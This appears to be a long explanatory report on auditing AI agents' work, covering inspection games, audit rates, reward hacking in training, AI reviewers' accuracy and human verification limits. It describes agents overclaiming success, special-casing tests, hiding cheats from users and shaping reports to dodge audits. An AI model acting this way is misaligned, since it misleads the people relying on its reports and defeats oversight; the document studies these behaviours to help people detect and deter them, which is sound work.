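A 10% audit misses nine out of ten disastrous errors, and finding one after the work has gone out may be too late. The decision then has to be based on an estimate of the harm. If one summary in 1,000 would cause 100,000 minutes of damage, the expected loss is 100 minutes per summary, so it's better to spend the 60 minutes writing each one by hand.

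## Setting an audit rate when the agent responds to audits

So far, we have assumed that audits can reveal the agent's defect rate d but not change it. But a human contractor who knows that somebody may inspect the work has a reason to report it honestly. If an AI agent or its supplier responds in the same way, d depends on the audit rate, and we can't use the all-or-none rule to decide how much to check. Game theorists call this situation an *inspection game*.

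### The inspection game

In this version, the agent can report honestly or overclaim, and the auditor can tell which only by auditing. Suppose an overclaim gains the agent 1 point, and an agent caught overclaiming ends up 5 points worse off than one that gets away with it. The auditor loses 1 point for each audit and gains 10 for catching an overclaim. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

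| | Auditor audits | Auditor trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent overclaims | −4, 9 | 1, 0 |
| Agent reports honestly | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

In every cell, one player would do better by switching. If the agent always overclaims, the auditor should always audit. The agent then does better by being honest, but auditing an honest agent is a waste, so the auditor should stop. Once the audits stop, the agent gains by overclaiming again.

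The way out is for both players to choose at random. If the auditor audits a share a of reports, an overclaim earns the agent 1 − 5a points on average, which is zero when a is 20%. If a share q of reports are overclaims, an audit earns the auditor 10q − 1 points, which is zero when q is 10%. At those two rates, neither player can gain by changing, so they form an equilibrium. In general:

- audit rate = gain from overclaiming ÷ gap between reward and penalty
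- share of overclaims = cost of an audit ÷ reward for a catch

These are a simple case of the formulas that *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives for a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that checks the answers. Each player's rate depends on the other player's payoffs, which leads to some odd results.

| Change | Audit rate | Overclaims |
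|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Gap doubles to 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Gain from overclaiming doubles to 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Cost of an audit doubles to 2 | 20% | 20% |
| Reward for a catch doubles to 20 | 20% | 5% |

The share of overclaims in the game corresponds to d, because it is measured among the reports that look like successes. For the analyst's brief, an audit takes 27 minutes and catching a defect saves 590 minutes, so d would settle at 27/590, or 4.6%. That is also the break-even rate in the all-or-none rule, so a responsive agent would end up at the threshold between checking everything and checking nothing.

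If the acceptance rate is 80%, a d of 4.6% means that the agent overclaims about 19% of its failures. If the acceptance rate is 95%, it overclaims 91% of them. An agent that failed on fewer than 4.6% of its tasks could overclaim every failure, and audits still wouldn't be worthwhile.

If audits miss some overclaims, both the audit rate and the share of overclaims rise. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) includes the chance that an inspection detects a violation. If audits catch 70% of overclaims, the audit rate in the example rises from 20% to 29% and the share of overclaims from 10% to 14%. If they catch less than 20%, the agent does better by overclaiming even when the auditor checks everything.

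### Heavier penalties

Doubling the gap between reward and penalty in the example halves the audits but leaves overclaims at 10%. The heavier penalty would deter the agent if the auditor kept auditing at the old rate. But when the agent overclaims less, the auditor has less reason to audit, and cuts back until the agent does equally well by overclaiming or being honest. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime, and it became known as the *paradox of penalties*.

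The paradox depends on who receives the penalty. In the model used by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine increases the reward for inspecting and violations fall. If the auditor in the example received the extra 5 points, the reward for a catch would be 15 and overclaims would fall to 6.7%.

Laboratory experiments with people support only half of the paradox. In Heiko Rauhut's *Higher punishment, less control?* (2009), one of the studies that Agarwal and colleagues cite, harsher punishment led to fewer inspections, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced violations. People seem to react to the size of a penalty without fully working out that inspectors will check less often. Another study that Agarwal and colleagues cite, by Nosenzo and colleagues, found that fines reduced violations in a version of the game where the theory predicts that they will.

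A heavier penalty may well help when the auditor is checking a person. An auditor who wants to be sure of the effect has to keep the audit rate up even after overclaims become rare, when auditing seems least useful.

### Committing to a rate in advance

An auditor can avoid the paradox by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it. If the auditor in the example commits to 21%, just above the equilibrium rate, the agent loses an average of 0.05 points per overclaim, so honesty is its better choice.

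Commitment greatly reduces the auditor's losses. Suppose the 10 points for a catch are the harm it prevents. In the equilibrium without commitment, the auditor loses an average of 1 point per report, 0.2 from audits and 0.8 from overclaims that get through. With commitment, the auditor loses 0.21 points, all from audits. Commitment also makes a heavier penalty useful again, because doubling the gap lets the auditor lower the committed audit rate to 11%.

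The hard part is keeping to the promised audit rate, because every audit of an honest agent finds nothing and the auditor is always tempted to skip the next one. A team can make its commitment more believable by having software choose which deliverables to audit at random and by reserving reviewers' time in advance.

Michael Maschler introduced this kind of commitment into inspection games in the 1960s. He was working on arms control, where an inspector has only a few inspections to spread over a longer period. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends these games to allow several violations with different rewards. Here the player being inspected can see each inspection, and the game ends when an inspection uncovers a violation.

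Suppose a supplier delivers a report every week for ten weeks, and the customer can afford two full audits. Let b be the penalty for a caught violation as a multiple of the gain from a successful one. With n weeks and m audits left, the customer should audit this week with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) adds up C(n, i) × bᵐ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i weeks out of n.

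| Penalty for getting caught | Chance of an audit in week 1 |
|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 20% |
| Equal to the gain (b = 1) | 17.9% |
| Four times the gain (b = 4) | 12.9% |

If there is no penalty, the customer spreads the audits evenly. When the penalty is heavier, a smaller chance of an audit deters the supplier, so the customer can keep more audits in reserve. When b is 1, the chance of an audit in week 2 is 19.6% if both audits remain and 10% if the customer has already used one.

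The customer doesn't need to know whether an earlier violation went undetected, because the best schedule depends only on the number of weeks and audits left. If the customer commits to this schedule, the supplier complies as long as audits remain. Once both audits are used, nothing deters the supplier, so if they fall in the first four weeks, it can commit violations in the other six without being audited.

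A customer can avoid this by giving each report a fixed 20% chance of being audited, whatever happened in earlier weeks, so the risk of an audit never disappears. The drawback is that the workload varies, and about one ten-week period in nine would have no audits.

### Auditing claims of success

The basic game treats all reports alike, but an agent that admits failure has already told the auditor what an audit would find. Auditing makes more sense for reports that the agent would gain by faking.

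Economists have long studied this idea in lending, insurance and tax. In Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, a lender pays to inspect a borrower's finances only when the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that auditing such reports at random is generally better than auditing all of them. In Das, Yu and Zhang's *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the auditor also commits to a separate audit probability for each possible report.

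Tax offices focus their audits on people who report low incomes, because people gain by understating what they earn. An AI agent gains by reporting a failure as a success, so audits can be limited to the tasks it reports as successes. If an agent succeeds on 70 of 100 tasks and admits the 30 failures, auditing 20% of its reported successes takes 14 audits, while auditing 20% of all tasks takes 20. The deterrent is just as strong, because any failure reported as a success would still face a 20% chance of an audit. The saving is larger for agents that fail more often, as long as they admit their failures.

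But agents may then change their reports to avoid audits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied this in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), using models that had to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. The auditor tested a claim about a part by changing that part and checking whether the answer changed. Each part got only three tests, so the results were noisy and even a truthful report could lose points.

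If the auditor concentrated on the parts the model called important, the model could protect its score by calling important parts unimportant. A simulated agent that maximised its expected score did this for 36.9% of the parts. It always reported truthfully when the audits didn't depend on its report. Reserving 10% of the audits for parts chosen independently of the report brought truthful reporting to about 98%.

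If someone audits only claims of success and penalises every small fault, an agent could avoid an audit by describing finished work as "partly done". The person might then redo work that was already good. With a budget of 20 audits a month, using two of them to check admitted failures and vague reports would reduce this risk.

### Whether an AI agent responds

The inspection game doesn't require players to calculate their best strategy. In a version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, people copy whoever seems to be doing better, so violations spread when violators do better than people who comply. Training an AI model has a similar effect, because it makes rewarded behaviour more common. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely.

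A deployed model usually has fixed weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Catching it overclaiming on Monday doesn't change how likely it is to overclaim on Tuesday, unless somebody changes its instructions or saves a note for it to read. For this agent, d doesn't depend on a. The analyst should set the audit rate based on the defects that audits catch and the information they provide, without raising it for deterrence.

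Audits can still deter in three ways: during training, through instructions, or through the supplier's fear of losing business.

### Audits during training

A developer who trains a model on automatic tests may teach it to cheat on them. A stronger check would catch the cheating but may cost too much to run on every answer. The developer then faces the same problem as the auditor, except that the penalty now changes the model.

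Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, started with a small model that cheated in about 24% of its attempts at programming problems by supplying its own version of the function meant to test its code. An answer earned 3.5 points if it passed the weak test and 0.5 if it failed. If an audit showed that a pass came from cheating, the score dropped to −2.5.

On a problem that the model can't solve, undetected cheating therefore scores 3 points more than an honest failure and 6 points more than cheating that is caught. By the formula above, random audits would have to cover more than half of the passes to make cheating unprofitable. The budget covered only a third, and random audits failed to prevent cheating. Late in training, the model cheated in 36% to 56% of attempts.

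Li and colleagues reduced cheating without a larger budget by auditing the problems with the fewest passing attempts first. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces the ones that score above average, so a cheat is reinforced most strongly when few other attempts pass. Cheating fell to nearly zero within about ten training steps in all three runs, and this took about half as many audits as the random method.

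The penalty was essential too. When a caught cheat scored the same as an honest failure, auditing the problems with the fewest passes was no better than auditing at random. This also fits the formula, because without a penalty the gap is no larger than the gain. Even auditing every pass would then only make cheating and honest failure equally good for the agent.

Random audits can work with a different training method. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), auditing a quarter of the outputs took 72 audits per run instead of 293, and still reduced cheating in every run.

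Auditors also need to avoid predictable mistakes. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) simulated monitors that made errors at random. When the monitor was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25, and training mostly favoured honest attempts. Realistic monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy, because the model learned to cheat in ways they consistently missed.

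### Training the solver and the auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues trained the auditor as well as the solver. Their solver, a version of Qwen2.5-7B specialised for coding, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor, a second copy of the model, either wrote a test that it predicted the program would fail or accepted the program.

Two players that learn gradually need not settle at the equilibrium. As the solver improves, the auditor loses its reason to check, and the solver's errors can return. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that could change the rewards between rounds. It chose among eight sets of rewards and gradually favoured those that had produced the best results on separate problems. An undetected wrong program counted as the worst result, and declining to answer counted as better than submitting a wrong program.

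The "hallucination" rate was the share of all the solver's responses, including those where it declined, in which it submitted a wrong program.

| Training method | Hallucinations after training |
|---|---|
| Solver and auditor, changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Solver and auditor, fixed rewards for correctness | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The hallucination rate before training was 61.9%, so only the method with changing rewards made much difference. It reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the best of the other three methods. Two of those three also had an auditor, so adding an auditor was not enough by itself.

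On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards hallucinated on 56.8%, compared with 84% for the solver trained with fixed rewards for correctness. But it also declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall, so someone who delegates work to it would have fewer false claims to check and more tasks to do by hand. Whether this is worthwhile depends on V, H and the cost of an escaped defect.

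Agarwal and colleagues ran each method only once, on a small model, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Programming is also unusually easy to audit because an auditor can run tests on a program, which isn't possible with a literature review.

### Telling the agent about audits

People who use a finished model can't retrain it, but they can tell it that somebody will check its work. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 programming tasks. One test in each task contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating. It cheated by writing special code for that test. Ghosh added one sentence to the model's instructions and counted how often it cheated.

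| Message in the added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| No added sentence | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and test results | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for tests | 1 |

The sentences had no measurable effect on ordinary tasks, where the model passed 28 or 29 out of 30 in every condition. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a small loss in performance.

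The threat of an audit probably didn't cause the improvement. The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer, and "This session is recorded" worked as well as a promise that a person would review the results. In a further test, Ghosh told the model that the session was recorded but that it also had a private tool that nobody recorded or reviewed. A model that feared detection might have used the private tool to cheat. The model cheated on only four of 60 tasks, and never through that tool. The sentences may have reminded the model of what the user wanted, though Ghosh notes that the data can't distinguish this from an expectation of getting caught.

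An agent can cheat on a test without overclaiming, because overclaiming depends on what it reports. In Ghosh's tests of three Claude models, the agents cheated 55 times in ordinary runs. When Ghosh asked for a final report that included anything the user should know, all 55 reports disclosed the special code. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats while they worked.

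Other evidence suggests that a warning does little to make models disclose more. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested whether models would mention hints in a question. They mentioned them 21.8% of the time when told that somebody was observing their reasoning and 20.7% of the time otherwise, a difference that could easily be chance. But when asked directly afterwards, models in the group without a warning confirmed seeing the hint 99.4% of the time. A direct question therefore seems a better way to get an honest report than a general warning.

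The agent isn't told the audit rate in any of these experiments, so they can't show whether a higher announced rate works better. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) provides some evidence on penalties. In its experiments, one GPT-4.1 agent proposed trades to another, which audited 30% of the proposals. The experiments varied how much the first agent would gain if a bad trade got through and lose if an audit caught it.

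| Gain if approved | Loss if caught | Average gain from misreporting | Audits that found a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 17% |

The third column assumes that every audit catches a misreport. An agent that cared only about its payoff would always misreport a bad trade in the first two cases and never in the third. The actual difference was three percentage points. Bańka and Chudziak interpret their results as deterrence, but the agent barely responded to a large change in incentives.

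Zhang and colleagues found that five Qwen and DeepSeek models nearly always chose the most profitable report when they could see the expected payoff of each option, but were much less consistent when they had only a description of the audit rule. A more capable model might work out the payoffs for itself, so a rule that is safe with today's agents could distort reports later.

For now, an instruction to report honestly is worth adding because it takes almost no effort. It doesn't justify fewer audits until a random sample shows that d has fallen.

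### Audits of a supplier

A company that sells an agent's work can respond to audits even if its model can't, because the company decides which model to run, how much to check before delivery and how to describe the results. Suppose the company saves $10 per deliverable by skipping its own checks and must refund $100 each time the customer catches it. Auditing just over 10% of deliverables would make skipping the checks unprofitable. If the company would instead lose a contract worth $5,000, the required rate falls to just over 0.2%.

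A second advantage of the refund is that the customer keeps it, so a larger refund gives the customer more reason to audit and the supplier more to lose, as with the fines in the model by Kolokoltsov and colleagues. Threatening to end the contract requires fewer audits, but an honest supplier could lose the contract over an occasional mistake, and a customer who audits one deliverable in 500 will learn almost nothing about d.

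A long relationship lets the customer adjust the rate to the supplier's record. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models a company that runs AI models for others and could secretly cut corners. The company has put up a deposit and values next period's income at 95% of this period's. In one set of calculations, auditing more after warning signs lowers the base audit rate needed to keep the company honest from 37% to 14.5%. An honest company raises few suspicions, so the customer rarely has to audit above the base rate.

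A customer's audits can deter a supplier only if that customer's business matters to the supplier. One subscriber among millions can't deter a large AI company by auditing a few briefs a month. Audits can still put pressure on the company if many customers publish their results, or if a large buyer makes a low overclaim rate a condition of the contract.

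## Making the check cheaper

A person who delegates a task can often make the result quicker to check by deciding, before the agent starts, what it must hand over. Fully checking one of the research summaries takes 90 minutes, while writing one by hand takes 60, so checking them all is never worthwhile. If each check took less than 53 minutes, checking them all would be the best choice at a defect rate of 10%.

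Speeding up checks also reduces the number of defects that get through, whereas improving the agent often doesn't. In the search model, halving κ, the average time to find a defect, roughly halves the share of deliverables that go out with a defect. With Lijo's figures, that share falls from 0.85% to 0.42%, and the best check at a defect rate of 10% takes 8 minutes instead of 12. When defects are rare, the best check can get longer, because a longer search is now worth the time. At a defect rate of 1%, it goes from 0.8 minutes to 2.1.

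### Tests the agent did not write

An agent that misunderstands a task can make the same mistake in its code and in the tests it writes for that code. In the database task described earlier, both of the agent's tests passed even though its code skipped some of the indexes. Tests written by someone else are less likely to contain the same mistake, and running them takes almost no human time.

Checking scripts take time to write. Suppose the analyst spends three hours on one that compares a brief's nine figures with the filings, and it cuts each check from 27 minutes to two. By the eighth brief, the script has saved more time than it took to write, so it suits a quarterly report better than a one-off.

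The tests can also be wrong, so someone who rejects work because it failed a test may be throwing away good work. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI auditor examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported that 25.7% of them had a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable as set. The figure was 14.1% for coding and 41.5% for medicine. For example, a test may accept only records sorted in descending order when the instructions don't specify an order, or reject a correct program because its output lacks a final line break. Wang and colleagues suggest that experts take so much context for granted that they don't notice what their instructions leave out.

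An agent can also write code just to satisfy a test, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in Ghosh's experiments. Keeping some tests hidden makes this harder, but then the agent can't use them to find its own mistakes.

### Looking at the result instead of the report

If the task was to change a booking, the quickest check is often to look at the booking. In the one setting where the simulated customer could check the result directly, Advani found that agents falsely reported success in only 3% of their failures. To check this way, a person needs access to the system and has to know exactly what it should contain after the change.

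Even a crude automated check can help. On AppWorld, the benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents that falsely reported success had typically read a lot of data and changed nothing. A program can search the log for changes and flag any run that needed one but made none.

This kind of check misses cases where the agent gets the right result without following the required procedure. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues, which found that 27% to 78% of the recorded successes in an earlier version of the customer service benchmark broke a procedure, for instance by skipping a required policy check. A refund can therefore be in the database even though nobody established that the customer was entitled to it.

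### Sources and records

The brief takes 27 minutes to check because each of its nine figures takes three minutes to look up. If the agent had to link every figure to its line in the filing, and each lookup then took one minute, the check would take nine minutes. A full check would then be worthwhile at any defect rate above 1.5%, down from 4.6%.

A figure can be wrong even if its link leads to the correct line of the correct filing, because the agent may have copied the year-to-date figure instead of the quarterly one. Readers also can't find omissions by following links.

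To check an agent's research, a person needs a record of how it got its results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate some or all of the research process. Code was available for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method of checking that a finding was new. The sample is small and mostly covers AI research. Seeds and logs are easy to save during a run and may be impossible to recover later, so it's best to ask for them in the original instructions.

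### Smaller units of work

Suppose a task has five steps that would each take a person an hour, and the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all five right only 59% of the time. If the person spends an hour checking the finished work and redoes everything when it fails, they spend an average of 183 minutes. If they instead check each step for 12 minutes and redo only the ones that fail, they spend an average of 90 minutes.

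The split is worthwhile unless each handover adds more than about 18 minutes, for example to write new instructions or remember where things stood. But it saves nothing if the person could have found and fixed the one bad step after the agent finished.

Someone who can't check every step has to choose which ones to check. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) planted faults in more than 100 AI workflows and measured how much each one damaged the final result. Faults in the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step, where a misread instruction can affect everything that follows, did the second most. Steps that combined several inputs were also vulnerable. This suggests checking the final deliverable first and then the agent's initial plan.

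If several agents have attempted the same task, a good place to start checking is where they disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had an AI auditor compare answers only at the points where their reasoning diverged. This was about three percentage points more accurate than taking the majority answer, while an ordinary AI judge did no better than the majority. The models were small and are now old. The auditor also never examines a mistake that all the agents share.

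### Credit for an honest failure

Instructions can give the agent an acceptable way to report failure. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, did this in a project where agents turn equations from an online mathematical handbook into formal statements and then prove them. The agents must either prove each statement completely or list it as unproven with a reason, and either outcome completes the stage. Mei and Douglas worried that an unsupervised agent might secretly skip some of the work.

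Somebody has to read those lists, although in this project another agent fixes the simple problems first. As discussed earlier, the agent may also give up on work it could have finished.

An AI reviewer may be a bad choice for deciding who gets credit, because confident wording misleads it. In Advani's tests, all 25 combinations of model and prompt tended to give false claims of success higher completion ratings than honest reports of failure.

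### What a computer-checked proof leaves to check

A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof automatically, so nobody has to read it, however long it is. Ding and colleagues rank methods of checking by strength. They put proof assistants at the top, followed by tests that a computer can run and by physical experiments, with a model's opinion near the bottom.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A statement with the wrong sign or the wrong range of numbers can still be provable. Its assumptions can also contradict each other, which makes any conclusion provable and the theorem worthless. This happened to Mei and Douglas with a statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, a pair of standard mathematical functions. One AI model translated the formal statement back into English, and another classified the translation as matching the original.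 Only a review of the proof revealed the contradiction.

Mei and Douglas therefore added two mechanical checks to the AI ones. One calculates both sides of an equation at sample points to see whether they are equal. The other replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one, and if the proof still works, the assumptions are probably contradictory. The table compares the combined checks with a single verdict from GPT-5.5.

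| Statements | Wrong, among those accepted: GPT-5.5 | Wrong, among those accepted: combined | Correct ones flagged: GPT-5.5 | Correct ones flagged: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The combined checks miss fewer wrong statements but make people review many more correct ones. Careful work would contain far fewer errors than the test sets did, so suppose that 50 of 1,000 statements about special functions are wrong. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.5 alone would flag about 210 statements and miss five wrong ones, while the combined checks would flag about 480 and miss one. If a person needs ten minutes to review each flagged statement, catching the four additional errors takes about 44 more hours. The extra review is worthwhile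 if each missed error would waste more than 11 hours.

Mei and Douglas spent two person-months formalising about 1,000 of the handbook's entries, or roughly 20 minutes per entry. Even with human involvement, the statements can still be wrong. Expert review found 205 defects in 617 pairs of informal and formal statements from existing research projects.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Most work has no proof assistant to check it, and the obvious substitute is a second AI model. Advani tested how well AI judges separate false claims of success from true ones, using AUROC. This is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

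Across five models and several prompts, no judge scored above 0.65 on the customer service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 0.64, when it read the conversation without the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification, which the agent never saw, didn't help.

A simple text classifier that learns which words and word pairs tend to accompany false claims scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. It took about a thousandth of a second per conversation, while the AI judge took four seconds.

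Advani also reports that when each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge found 13%. This comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the published figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the conversations the classifier sorted but about 45% of those the judge sorted. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the second group could find only about 22% of its false claims. The AUROC scores of 0.83 and 0.64 are the better comparison because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false claims are.

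Half of the conversations the classifier flagged were false alarms. When it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 0.7. Labelling 50 to 100 examples of each kind from the new setting brought a version of it back to around 0.8. The analyst would have to check about 450 briefs to find 50 false claims, because the agent makes a false claim in 11% of the briefs it reports as done. A company with thousands of customer conversations a day could easily check that many.

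Advani's judges are now several releases old, and they could only read a record of what had happened. The newer reviewer in Lijo's experiment could open the companies' filings, and it caught every planted error when it looked up all nine lines. A reviewer that can check the evidence probably has a large advantage over one that has only the agent's account.

Wang and colleagues' auditor, which could open the files behind each task, also did fairly well. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 faults in it. The auditor fully identified 14 of these and partly identified three more. Of its 24 findings, 58% fully matched one of the fixes, and some of the others were real faults that the maintainers hadn't addressed.

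AI reviewers can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had two people and five models label the same items in an astronomy pilot study, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading models from different companies scored 0.60 with each other, while the five models scored only 0.17 to 0.26 against the human labels. Testing one AI reviewer against another would therefore have made it look far more reliable than testing it against the human labels. But the two people agreed with each other at only 0.17, so their labels are an unreliable standard too.

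### Judging research proposals

Some work cannot be checked against a filing or database. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

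The human figure is also uncertain. Anthropic notes that a more common measure of agreement between researchers gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. A commenter on the forum post introducing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the model had made enough effort, since people spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might improve both scores.

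Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two of them scored near chance and one scored below it. For now, a person choosing between research proposals can't save much time by asking a model to choose.

### What AI reviewers cost

Wang and colleagues' audit cost about $0.60 per task. At that price, auditing all 34,285 tasks would cost about $21,000, close to the $19,000 cost of having an expert review each of GDPval's 220 public tasks once.

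Other methods cost far more relative to the work they check. Ro and colleagues compared several, including having models debate an answer and asking a stronger model to criticise it. Checking an output multiplied its cost by up to 53 and the waiting time by up to 29. The more expensive methods weren't always more accurate, and some made the results worse. At 53 times the original cost, a two-cent task would come to about a dollar, which is still much cheaper than an expert. A task costing $26.54, the Claude Fable 5.2 average mentioned earlier, would come to about $1,400, almost four times the cost of having an expert do a GDPval task by hand.

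Lijo tested whether a cheap model with a reviewer could replace a stronger model working alone. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs from 20 sets of filings and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them. For comparison, Sonnet also wrote the briefs by itself. The reviewer found nothing to correct in Haiku's drafts, and the final briefs from both methods had no errors. Using the drafter and reviewer together cost 2.2 times as much as using Sonnet alone and took 3.2 times as long.

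Finding no errors in twenty briefs is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%, and the reviewer might have found errors on a harder task. Sessions in Lijo's experiment also cost less than two cents on average. At GDPval's median wages, a reviewer that added five cents to each brief would pay for itself if it prevented one ten-hour mistake in about 10,000 briefs. The result is a good reason to measure the drafter's error rate before adding a reviewer, but it is only weak evidence against using reviewers in general.

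### Whether human checking is the lasting limit

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's capacity to check it will limit how much of that work is useful. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking it is

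expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience.

Companies will automate a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it, but this is safe only if they can also afford to check the work. Computing power can grow quickly, while experts have limited hours and need years to build experience. Companies can therefore afford to automate more and more tasks that they can't afford to check, which creates the pressure described earlier to skip checks.

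Catalini, Hui and Wu don't think AI reviewers solve this, because a reviewer that shares the agent's blind spots will approve its mistakes. In Murray's article *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, Catalini says that using AI to check AI creates a false sense of confidence.

Several of the results above support them. AI judges were poor at spotting false claims of success, agreed with each other much more than with people, and have made no progress at choosing between research proposals. When automatic checks worked well, people had usually supplied something first, such as labelled examples for the classifier or the right theorem for the proof assistant.

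Other results suggest the limit is looser than the argument implies. How long a check takes depends partly on how the delegator sets up the work, and a few links or a script can make checking several times faster. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept this, and recommend tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect. They also treat proofs and protein structures as easy to check. Their argument is therefore strongest for work such as corporate strategy, where the outcome may not be known for years and there is little to compare the work with in the meantime.

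Checking also doesn't have to grow in step with output. If a random sample of 299 deliverables has no defects, it rules out a 1% defect rate with 95% confidence, whether the agent then produces 1,000 more or 100,000, as long as neither the agent nor the kind of work changes. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect people to resort to sampling, and describe a future in which the share of work that people can verify shrinks towards zero, but under those conditions even a tiny share can be enough. Human checking limits output more when models and tasks change often, or when a single rare mistake would be disastrous.

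Part of the claim is also true by definition. In the model, a check that a machine can carry out, such as a software test, counts as part of the agents' work rather than as checking. Human checking is then whatever machines can't yet do, so automating more checks could never show that human checking had stopped being a limit. A better test is whether the human time needed per useful deliverable keeps falling, as measured by figures like Mei and Douglas's 20 minutes per entry.

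The supply of checkers could still shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, and Catalini, Hui and Wu fear that automating junior jobs will leave too few experienced people to check what agents produce. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly where AI replaces people's work instead of assisting with it. This doesn't show a shortage of experts yet, which would take years to appear. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose simulated practice to replace the lost experience. Teams could also train new reviewers on deliverables with planted defects, which they may already use to measure their current reviewers.
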